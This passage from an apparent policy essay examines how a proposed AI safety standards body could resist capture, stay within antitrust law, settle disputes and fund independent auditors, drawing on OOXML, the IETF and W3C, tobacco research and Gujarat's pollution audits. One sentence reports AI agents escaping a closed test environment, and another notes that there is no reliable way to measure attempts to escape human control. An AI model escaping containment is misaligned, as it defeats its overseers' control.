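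Many of these countries soon lost interest. At least seven of the nine that voted yes didn't vote in a later ballot, according to *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*. Members that stop voting can make later work harder, since a committee may need a minimum turnout.

The best evidence of recruitment comes from Sweden. Just before the Swedish standards institute, SIS, decided how the country should vote, 23 companies joined its working group. IDM's *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* reports that all 23 were Microsoft partners and voted yes, while six of the original members voted no and three abstained. Linux Pro Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* (2007), which relies on a free-software group that opposed the result, puts the number of partners at about 20.

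Joining was cheap. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reports fees of 2,000 kronor for a small company's membership and 15,000 kronor for a place in the working group. All 23 places would have cost roughly $50,000, about half what the steel companies spent.

An SIS spokeswoman told The Local that its rules did not prevent late joining and that "both sides joined very late". Microsoft admitted that an employee had sent partners an improper email. However, its *Open XML* argues that the partners were free to vote as they wished, that IBM had contacted them too, and that Google had also joined late, to vote no. SIS annulled the vote, and Sweden abstained in the international ballot. Accounts of SIS's reasons conflicted, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007).

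Microsoft responded to the failed September ballot with a press release, *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007). It accurately reported that 51 ISO members, or 74% of the qualified votes, had supported OOXML, but left out the separate count of participating members, where support was only 53%.

The countries had sent in 3,500 comments, which organisers reduced to just over 1,000 separate issues, according to ISO (2008). Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with them. Working eight hours a day, they would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. They discussed the issues that countries considered most important and settled the others by voting. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did so for OOXML to pass. IP-Watch's *Office Open XML Officially Approved As International Standard* (2008) pointed out that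 the 75% approval figure excluded nine abstentions. Counting those, 24 of the 41 participating members, or 59%, had voted yes.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, reports doubts about whether members had enough time to see the final revisions, or saw them at all, before voting. The management boards of ISO and IEC could send an appeal to a conciliation panel only if two-thirds of a board's members agreed. No appeal won that support, and in August 2008 the boards cleared OOXML for publication. Six national members, including South Africa, then publicly questioned ISO's relevance, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

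It is hard to say how far this was capture. The first ballot failed despite the new members, and the text changed before the second. The late joiners were not a reliable bloc either. Venezuela, one of them, voted yes in September but later appealed. Microsoft's opponents also had commercial interests. But Microsoft had a big advantage because it started with a finished text. Everyone else had to find the problems in 6,000 pages, and the delegates had five days to fix them. If SAFA's founders sent ISO a long, finished standard on AI testing, countries with few AI specialists would be in much the same position.

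### Which defences would have worked

Standards bodies have four common defences against this kind of conduct, and none of them would have stopped all three cases.

| Defence | Hydrolevel | Allied Tube | OOXML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance rule | No | Probably not | Possibly in Sweden, but not at ISO |
| Conflict-of-interest rule | Yes, if it covered private contacts | No | No |
| Waiting period for new voters | No | Yes | Yes in Sweden, but perhaps not in the final ballot |
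| Published votes and decisions | Probably | No | No |

Balance rules are the best-known defence, but they did surprisingly badly. ANSI limits any one interest group to a third of a body that writes safety standards, and usually keeps it below a majority in other bodies. Neither limit would have helped Hydrolevel, because Hardin wrote his reply without a vote. In the Allied Tube case, the 230 recruits were only 29% of voters, so even the one-third limit might not have stopped them. NFPA would have had to count the steel industry's other allies as well, and apply a rule that ANSI designed for committees to an open meeting.

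In Sweden the new companies had more than two-thirds of the votes, far above either limit. But many of Microsoft's partners also used its products, so they could have claimed to be users rather than producers. At ISO each country has one vote, so limits on industry groups don't apply to the final count.

A conflict-of-interest rule would have kept James away from any question about a competitor's product. Hardin is a harder case because he did not work for McDonnell & Miller. A form that asked only about his current job might have shown no conflict, even though the conglomerate ITT controlled his employer and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. ASME would also have needed to bar anyone who privately discussed a question with one of the companies involved from answering it. Such rules are much less useful against packed meetings, since nearly everyone who votes on an industrial standard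 has some stake in it.

NFPA allows people to vote only if they have been members for 180 days, as Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas* explains. That rule would have excluded anyone the steel companies signed up just before the 1980 meeting. In Sweden, 19 of the 23 companies reportedly applied after 23 August 2007, within days of the vote, so even a one-month wait would have excluded them.

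A patient company can still plan ahead. NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026), from the fire sprinkler industry's association, urged eligible members to attend that year's meeting and recommended how to vote. More than 90 NFSA members and staff sit on NFPA's technical committees. This is ordinary, open participation, but it shows how much influence an organised industry can have without breaking any rule.

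NFPA also protects its process by now treating members' votes at the meeting only as recommendations to a smaller Standards Council, which considers the whole record before issuing a standard (NFPA, 2024). *High drama at the NFPA. 14 AWG Copper Clad Aluminum Conductors*, a forum post by brycenesbitt, describes a case in which the council rejected the members' vote on a type of wire, amid accusations of vote rigging and several references to Allied Tube. The council's power to reject votes makes packing a meeting less useful, but it gives firms more reason to try to influence the council.

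After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing all written questions about its codes along with its answers. If it had done so in 1971, Hydrolevel could have seen Hardin's reply at once, and other engineers might have noticed the mistake. While reviewing its answers for publication, ASME occasionally found technical errors and corrected them. Publishing votes helped less in the OOXML case. Critics could show how the new members had voted, but only after the ballot, and the second ballot still passed.

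A new AI body could adopt all four defences fairly easily, with some changes. A waiting period has no effect at the start, when all members join at the same time. A balance rule would need to count a developer and the cloud companies that partly own it and sell its models as one interest. But all four defences deal with votes and official decisions, and a frontier developer's main advantage may be that it wrote the first draft and is the only one with the test data.

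### What US law lets competitors agree

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually judge safety standards this way because standards can help competition, for instance by letting buyers compare products.

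The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which AMTSO relied on, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying organisations under the rule of reason. It also limits the damages they may have to pay. A company that wins a competition case can normally recover three times its losses, so a start-up that lost $10 million could claim $30 million. If the standards organisation had notified the Justice Department and the FTC of its work in time, the start-up could claim only $10 million from it.

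But the statute doesn't protect the companies that take part. SAFA might qualify while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed fully exposed to antitrust liability for anything they agreed to in its meetings. The statute also doesn't cover agreements to set prices or divide markets. The companies could get similar protection for joint research, including some testing, if they notified the government under the older law that the 2004 statute amended.

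SAFA might not qualify anyway, because the statute protects only open and balanced bodies, and the founders had not said publicly how other companies would join or vote. A small closed body could move faster, but its members would take a greater legal risk. Under the Hydrolevel judgment, the body could also have to pay for what members did in its name.

Competition law gives companies much more freedom to ask the government for a rule than to agree on one among themselves. Three developers can jointly lobby Congress to require a 30-day safety review before every release, even if the law would hurt smaller rivals. If they agree among themselves to adopt the same review, a court can examine whether the agreement unreasonably restrains trade.

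### Why a shared test differs from a shared slowdown

Suppose three developers adopt the same test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and each publishes its scores. They still compete, and customers who care about safety can choose between them more easily. This is close to what standards organisations have always done, and the legal risk is probably low as long as the test isn't a pretext for excluding someone.

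Now suppose the three agree that none of them will train a larger model before July. Their customers have to wait longer for better models and can't avoid the delay by switching among the three. The developers could reply that the delay prevents accidents, but the Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to this kind of argument. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and left that question to Congress.

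In 1969 the US Justice Department also sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of slowing the development of pollution controls by agreeing not to compete on it. The carmakers settled. An agreement among AI companies to slow development would differ in that it would delay a technology that might endanger the public, rather than one that would protect it. A court might care about this difference, but the companies would still be competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

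A promise to withhold any model that fails a published test carries an intermediate risk under competition law. It limits what customers can buy, but it is tied to a specific danger, and a developer can release the model after fixing the problem. A fixed 30-day wait for every model would be harder to defend if testers needed only ten days. An emergency slowdown coordinated by a standards body, an idea Hassabis has raised, would be riskier still without government supervision.

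Penalties raise a similar problem. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to stop selling an untested model, its developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Each company would be legally safer deciding alone, as browser makers do with certificates, but would risk losing customers.

### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow AI development together to make it safer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, alleging antitrust violations, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs want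 to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The subscribers argue in their lawsuit that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers trace the alleged coordination to a July 2026 statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

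The case looks difficult to win. The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement, and chief executives who praise an idea in public have not clearly committed their companies to anything. The July statement was a request for government action, which companies are generally free to make. The subscribers would also have to show that development slowed and that this harmed them. But a more detailed private agreement would give future plaintiffs better evidence, so even if the suit fails, it may discourage the companies from making one.

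The subscribers accept that a company may slow its own work for safety, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Fortune reported later in September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had escaped from a closed test environment. Such a pause is lawful if OpenAI decides on it alone, but the competitive pressure that the July statement described makes companies reluctant to pause on their own.

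The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also thinks AI is dangerous, and said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control safety. His objection to the slowdown is therefore quite close to the fourth view, that companies shouldn't make these decisions without the government.

Public accounts of the suit date from September and report no ruling. They describe a complaint about slowing development, not about SAFA's plans for tests, incident reports and auditors, so a court could let the suit proceed without casting much doubt on those plans.

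Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote that the US government could help by mediating talks between the companies, or at least by enabling them. It could enable them without taking part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. They may both be right, because developers can probably design a shared test under existing law but would take a much bigger legal risk by agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

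It is also unclear who could issue such a waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, but others could still sue, so this would not have blocked the subscribers' case. Congress could pass an exemption that blocks private suits too. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence, including against private suits, when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. However, officials have to supervise these agreements closely, which is more involvement than Amodei asked for. President Trump would also have to agree, and he dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

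Regulators could take the more modest step of publishing guidance. They could fairly easily specify which information about tests and incidents companies may share. Guidance would help much less with a coordinated slowdown, because courts don't have to follow it and customers could still sue.

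## How disputes are settled when consensus fails

Even without paid voters in a meeting, some members will still object after everyone has seen the evidence, and someone has to decide whether the work goes ahead. At the IETF, a chair decides and has to give reasons. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, referred its hardest case to its director and then to a vote of its members. In an earlier W3C dispute, several browser makers lost the argument, left and wrote the standard themselves.

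### A chair's judgement at the IETF

The IETF has no formal members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. To gauge opinion, a chair may ask people to hum for one design or the other. Resnick thinks chairs should use the hum only to choose where the discussion starts. If most people hum for a design, the chair can ask the others what is wrong with it.

Under an older IETF rule, 51% support is not rough consensus and 99% is better than rough. The rule sets no threshold between the two, and Resnick thinks percentages can't settle the question anyway. Consensus depends on whether the group has answered each objection, and a chair who overrides one has to tell the objector why.

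This approach might have defeated the steel companies that recruited 230 voters against plastic conduit. Resnick imagines an engineer who loses an argument and gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to email the group in support. The chair asks each of them for new information about the problem, and nobody replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus against all hundred. But Resnick admits an appeals body would find it very hard to sort out such a case.

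*The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) sets out the appeals process. Suppose an engineer warns that a new protocol will keep sending data into a network that is already congested, and the chair declares rough consensus without answering her. She must first raise the matter with the chair, who can reopen the discussion. If that fails, she can go to the area director, who oversees all the groups in that technical field. Her next appeal is to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up mainly of the area directors, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), whose decision on technical merit is final. She can appeal further, to the trustees of the Internet Society, a related non-profit, only if she claims that the rules themselves are unfair.

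Someone appealing an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) decision doesn't need to have taken part in the group's work, but must appeal within two months of the decision becoming public. The people judging the appeal have no fixed deadline. Bradner explains that the IETF deliberately gave up speed to leave room for real agreement. The Internet Architecture Board can cancel a decision by the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), but can't make the decision for it. The IESG may waive some of the rules for a particular standard, but never the right of appeal.

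A committee of volunteers, drawn at random from people who regularly attend IETF meetings, chooses most of the IESG and the IAB. Many of the people it picks work for large technology companies, but the companies don't appoint them.

### The appeal over post-quantum encryption

A dispute that began in 2025 over TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites, has tested this system severely. A future quantum computer could break the method TLS has traditionally used to agree on a secret key, so an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it later. The US standards institute NIST has published a replacement, ML-KEM, meant to resist quantum computers. Many systems use ML-KEM together with an older method, so the connection stays secret as long as either method remains unbroken. The IETF's TLS group had to decide whether to write a specification for using ML-KEM alone.

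Supporters mostly pointed to governments and companies whose security rules follow NIST, and some thought a single method would be simpler. Opponents replied that ML-KEM might have an undiscovered flaw, and that keeping the older method as a backup adds almost no overhead.

In April 2025 the group's chairs asked whether to adopt a draft as the starting point for this work. Of the 30 people who answered, 23 were in favour, six were against and one was ambivalent. The chairs declared rough consensus, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, one of the six opponents, appealed.

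The IESG's response to his first appeal to it, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), found no procedural failure by the area directors but declined to rule directly on his main point, the adoption. On the same day, 1 October, the IESG (2025) published stricter rules for appeals. It would not process any appeal that contained legal claims or personal attacks, although an objector could correct the appeal and resubmit it.

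Bernstein appealed again two weeks later. This time the IESG (2025) accepted that nobody had properly answered whether the chairs were right to find rough consensus. It gave the question to Paul Wouters, the area director whose handling of the dispute Bernstein was challenging. An area director would normally consider such a question first, and Wouters had stayed out of the IESG's discussion of the appeal, but Bernstein had little reason to expect a fresh opinion from him.

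Wouters upheld the chairs' decision and answered the objections one at a time in a reply posted in full on the IETF (2025) mailing list. Some objectors said that having no backup was a basic flaw. He replied that ML-KEM had no known flaw and that the IETF still allowed older methods to run without a backup. Others feared that outsiders would take any published specification as a recommendation. He answered that publishing would let the IETF put its warnings where programmers would read them.

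Wouters also wrote that the reasons against publishing "seem more based on personal opinions of risk and trust". This reply is weak because judging a backup unnecessary is also an opinion about risk. Capability thresholds for AI would produce many disputes of this kind, and a chair has no special authority to settle them.

In an April 2026 complaint on his website, Bernstein called the chairs' finding of consensus "simply wrong" (cr.yp.to, 2026). The IAB rejected his latest appeal on 30 June, more than 14 months after the chairs' decision. It also found that the area director's first summary of the responses "did not accurately describe the record", though a more precise account had followed. Because people quoted this finding selectively, the IAB clarified that it had neither accused anyone of bad faith nor found that consensus was absent. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*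 (Wouters, 2026) reproduces the clarification.

Agreeing to publish the specification was a separate decision. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs found no consensus after the first call for final comments, in December 2025, and declared rough consensus only after a third call, in July 2026. By then one earlier critic had said that changes to the draft resolved his technical objections. Dukhovni (2026), who had supported adoption, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the purpose of publishing was to give people who chose ML-KEM alone a stable specification. The specification would be informational, and the official registry would note that the IETF had made no statement about the suitability of ML-KEM alone, while the combined method would get a recommendation.

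The objectors had therefore won a delay, clearer warnings and a better status for the method they preferred. At least one of them, Rich Salz, who had voted against adoption, also kept working on the IETF's own rules. In May 2026 he was still co-writing *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft replacement for the 1996 rules of the same name.

The chairs damaged this fairly good record by using a number they would not explain. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, a chair replied that they would not release any further analysis. Ivezic, who runs a quantum security consultancy, thinks the group's decision was defensible but that the chairs should have told the public how they counted.

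By this stage, people were also treating the discussion as an election. Gutmann (2026) wrote on the same mailing list that the IETF votes in practice, whatever it calls the process, and that both sides had tried to stack the vote. In July, *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) proposed updating the rules on how groups make decisions.

The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments on the specification until 13 August. Bernstein was still disputing the consensus the next day in *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026). Answering an objection may not satisfy a determined opponent, but it lets everyone else judge whether the opponent had a fair hearing.

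### Copy protection at the World Wide Web Consortium

Companies, universities and non-profits pay fees to belong to the W3C. Until 2023 its rules gave the final say on disputed standards to its director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web.

In 2013 the W3C took on a standard called Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets a website such as Netflix send encrypted video to a browser component that decrypts it and prevents copying. Film studios wanted the protection, and browser makers were already building it.

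Some members objected to EME itself. The Ethereum Foundation (2017), a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, filed a formal objection that EME would inhibit the open web and went against the W3C's mission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also worried about United States law, under which bypassing copy protection can be illegal even for an otherwise lawful purpose. A researcher who found that the decryption component let websites spy on viewers might risk a lawsuit by showing how.

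After its first objection failed, the EFF offered to stop opposing EME if W3C members promised not to sue people working with the standard under copy-protection laws alone. A company could still sue someone for pirating its films, because piracy breaks copyright law, but it could not sue a researcher just for getting past the protection. The promise would also have covered people who adapted video for disabled viewers or built competing products.

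On 6 July 2017 the W3C's director overruled the objections and approved EME without the promise. Cory Doctorow, who represented the EFF, wrote that W3C executives repeatedly said they didn't think supporters of copy protection would compromise. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) similarly argues that there was no real debate left once the film studios' trade association and Netflix had insisted on copy protection.

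In its appeal, the EFF argued that the director should not have done this without first asking the members about the compromise. The appeal led to a vote, but only on whether to publish EME. According to Doctorow, quoted in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017), this was the W3C's first appeal, and 58.4% voted to publish. The count was 108 in favour and 57 against, with 20 abstentions.

Leaving out abstentions, 65% were in favour and 35% against, which is a clear majority but a poor consensus. The same split would narrowly fail the ISO/IEC requirement of two-thirds in favour and clearly fail the limit of a quarter against.

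The choice of question may have mattered even more. If 40 of the 108 supporters and all 57 opponents had been willing to accept EME with the promise, the compromise would have had 97 of 185 votes, a majority. The members never voted on it, so nobody knows whether it had that much support.

The W3C published EME on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day. Berners-Lee defended the standard by saying that encrypted video is safer inside a browser than in a downloaded app, according to MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation*. He had argued earlier that browser makers would build EME elsewhere if the W3C rejected it.

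The decision damaged the W3C's standing somewhat with digital rights groups but very little with the companies that had to use the standard. All the major browsers support EME. The losing side got no concession that protected researchers, and the EFF concluded that staying in the W3C had no further value.

### The council that replaced the director

Since 2023 a council has ruled on formal objections at the W3C, which the director used to do. The W3C had wanted for years to depend less on its founder, so the change was not simply a response to the EME dispute.

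The council consists of the W3C's chief executive, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. W3C members elect most of the people in both groups. Before hearing a case, the council can exclude anyone whose involvement would be a problem. It looks for consensus, votes if it can't reach one, and writes a report explaining its decision. Those who disagree can add a minority opinion. If at least 5% of W3C members support an appeal, the whole membership votes on it.

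A council's decision is harder to dismiss as one person's opinion, and a minority report at least shows the losing side that someone took its argument seriously. But a council might not have changed the result in 2017, because the members who elect it are the same ones who voted for EME, and it would have faced the same pressure from film studios and browser makers.

### When the browser makers left

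Those browser makers knew they could manage without the W3C because some of them had already done so. In 2004 the W3C wanted to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with XHTML 2, a stricter language. Existing web pages would not have worked as XHTML 2 without changes. Mozilla and Opera, which made competing browsers, wanted to extend HTML instead, so that old pages would keep working and new ones could behave more like ordinary software.

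Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML for web applications at a W3C workshop in June 2004 and lost an informal poll by 14 to 8. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple announced their own group, the WHATWG, to do the work.

Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer then had roughly nine-tenths of the browser market, did not join the companies that formed the WHATWG. But those companies could put their ideas straight into working browsers, which the W3C could not. By 2007 the W3C had started a new HTML group and taken the WHATWG's draft as its starting point, and two years later it gave up on XHTML 2.

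The WHATWG and the W3C stopped working together because the WHATWG wanted to update HTML continuously, while the W3C wanted finished versions. For several years each published its own version, and browser makers generally followed the WHATWG's where the two differed. In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop writing a separate version. It can still review the WHATWG's text and endorse copies of it, but the WHATWG decides what the standard contains.

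Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now run the WHATWG's steering group. Anyone can suggest a change, but a new feature normally needs interest from at least two browser makers. This rule avoids work on features nobody will build, but it also gives browser makers far more power than web developers and users.

The browser makers lost little by leaving because they left only one project. They remained W3C members and kept working there on other standards, such as the one that controls how pages look. Apple similarly remained in the CA/Browser Forum when it imposed its own limit on website certificate lifetimes in 2020, after the 2019 ballot to shorten them failed.

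The W3C's voting rules therefore worked only as long as the companies that had to build the result accepted it. An AI convener would have the same problem if OpenAI or Google rejected a capability threshold. The convener could give the largest developers more say, as the WHATWG does, but then it would be close to a company-run body. It could also discourage members from leaving, for instance by sharing warnings about stolen models or new attacks only with members that accept the common tests. However, withholding such warnings might make everyone less safe.

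Leaving could also do more harm in AI. The browser makers still needed a common standard after leaving, so they wrote one, but a developer that leaves a safety body can carry on with no shared rule.

### What losers were offered, and what SAFA's plans include

People accepted defeat more readily when they could examine the reasons for it, appeal to someone new, and get part of what they wanted. The IETF gave objectors most of this in the ML-KEM dispute, but it made defeat harder to accept by refusing to explain the count. The EFF got reasons and a vote, but no concession.

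The September accounts of SAFA don't set out how it would handle an objection.

| Feature | IETF | W3C since 2023 | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors get written reasons | Yes | Yes, in the council's report | Not set out |
| Someone else can review the decision | Yes, at several levels | Yes, the members can vote | Not set out |
| The largest companies don't appoint the judges | Yes, a randomly drawn committee chooses most of them | Mostly, the whole membership elects them | Not set out; the founders are choosing the first leaders |
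| Outsiders can read the arguments | Yes | Often, but members can keep some objections confidential | Not set out |

The independent board majority that Hassabis wanted would help in choosing judges, but the accounts of SAFA don't mention one. The founders could easily copy most of the other features before their first serious dispute, while nobody knows who will lose.

The IETF's openness would be harder to copy. The IETF refuses to consider any contribution that has to stay confidential, so everyone can check the arguments. An AI body can't adopt that rule because some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. Suppose a university biologist objects that a test misses one way of making a virus more dangerous. The developer replies that it tested for this and the model failed to help, but that publishing the details would tell others what to try. The chair could be right to reject the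 objection and still be unable to show outsiders why. A few independent specialists could examine the evidence in private and publish their conclusion under their own names, which would be less convincing than open records but better than the developer's word.

Appeals would also need deadlines. The IETF could spend 14 months considering whether a group should have adopted a draft, partly because work on the draft continued in the meantime. A developer appealing a failed safety test could not wait that long to release a model, but if it could release the model during the appeal, the test would not have prevented the release.

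## What industry funding does to a convener and its auditors

A convener's staff need salaries, as do the auditors who check whether companies follow its rules and the specialists who examine secret evidence in disputes. In frontier AI, developers have most of the money, and they can influence a body they fund without bribing anyone.

### Four ways money can bias a body

A funder can affect which topics a body works on. A convener might publish excellent, accurate tests of whether models help with cyberattacks but never study how fast companies should develop new models, because nobody offered to pay for that.

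Money also affects the choice of people. A developer that picks its own auditor will probably prefer one whose staff have views on AI similar to its own. Those staff may be completely honest and still overlook the same problems the developer does.

Funders can influence a convener without threatening to withdraw their money. If a convener has three equal funders, its chief executive knows that many of the staff could lose their jobs if it offends one of them.

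The crudest kind of influence is payment for a favourable verdict, which rarely takes an explicit deal. An auditor that fails a client's model may not get the work next year, and other developers will hear about it. With a ten-year contract, the auditor would worry less about losing work, but the contract would not stop a developer from choosing a friendly auditor in the first place.

### The tobacco industry's research committee

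In December 1953, soon after scientists reported that cigarette tar caused skin tumours in mice, the heads of several large US tobacco companies met in New York and turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The following month they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to help research "into all phases of tobacco use and health".

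The committee looked respectable. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had run the University of Michigan and a national cancer charity. Outside scientists chose most of the grants, and many recipients did good research. But much of the money went to research on the general biology of cancer and other diseases, not the effects of smoking. The companies' lawyers also chose some projects that the outside scientists never reviewed.

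Little kept saying that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies continued to call for more research. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until 1998, when the companies agreed to close it as part of a legal settlement with US states. That was 34 years after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used the committee in a long scheme to deceive the public.

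The companies benefited from the council's research without needing to buy false results. In a 1989 survey of scientists with the council's grants, nearly all said that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases. But most of the research was about other things, and its existence made the question of whether smoking caused disease look open.

A developer-funded AI body could delay a rule in the same way, by commissioning one more study of how to measure a danger. It would be harder to tell whether the delay was cynical, because the science is immature. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. The convener could guard against such delays by agreeing in advance what developers must do if the research is still inconclusive by a certain date.

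### The accounting board and stock options

The Financial Accounting Standards Board is a private body that writes accounting rules for American companies. The SEC recognises its rules, so it has had government backing since it began work in 1973. But until 2002 it depended on selling its publications and on voluntary contributions, many from the companies and accounting firms that used its rules.

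In 1993 the board proposed that companies record stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, as an expense. Options are a valuable form of pay, but companies usually recorded no cost for them. A company that reported a profit of $100 million and had given its staff options worth $20 million would have had to report $80 million instead.

Companies objected that nobody could value the options reliably and that lower profits would make it harder for young technology firms to raise money. The largest accounting firms, whose clients disliked the proposal, also opposed it. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop the proposal. Senator Joseph Lieberman later introduced a bill that would have required an SEC vote on every new accounting standard, which might have ended the board's independence.

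In December 1994 the board dropped its plan to make companies subtract the cost of stock options from profits. Its final standard, issued in 1995, let them disclose the cost in a note to their accounts instead, and nearly all did. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had pressed the board to back down, and later called this probably his biggest mistake in the job.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced the board's voluntary contributions with a compulsory fee on publicly traded companies. In December 2004 the board required companies to subtract the cost of stock options. Technology companies had again lobbied against this, and the House of Representatives had voted 312 to 111 to limit the rule, but the Senate never took up the bill.

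The levy probably helped, because companies could no longer punish the board by refusing to contribute. But it can't have been the only reason the board succeeded. Enron had made investors much more suspicious of company accounts, and hundreds of companies had already started to subtract the cost voluntarily. The pressure in 1994 had also come mostly through Congress, and a levy doesn't prevent that kind of pressure.

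The 2002 act put a new private body in charge of auditors, with the power to decide who may audit public companies and to fine those who do it badly, but companies still hired and paid their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. A private auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the air and water, and sent a report to the regulator.

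The scheme already had safeguards. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. For what they were paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

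The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the factory had no control over the fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
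- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of those factories too. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), while the engineers found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A reading just under the limit was probably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a very low one.

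Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came largely from the new arrangements rather than from finding more honest auditors.

The factories under the new system also cut their pollution modestly. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts.

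Because the researchers made the changes together, they couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, but they found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped in the second year. The pool's money was raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how well auditors behave when the whole industry pays into the pool.

The regulator's power to punish factories also mattered. In the year before the study, about one in ten had a utility, such as electricity, cut off at least once. A private AI body could copy the new audit system, but honest reports might do less good if nobody could act on them.

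### Who pays AI's auditors

According to Stan, each of the six signatories to the White House accord will hire its own external auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Anthropic has given the most detail about its plans. In September 2026 it said that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's, to test models and safeguards and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

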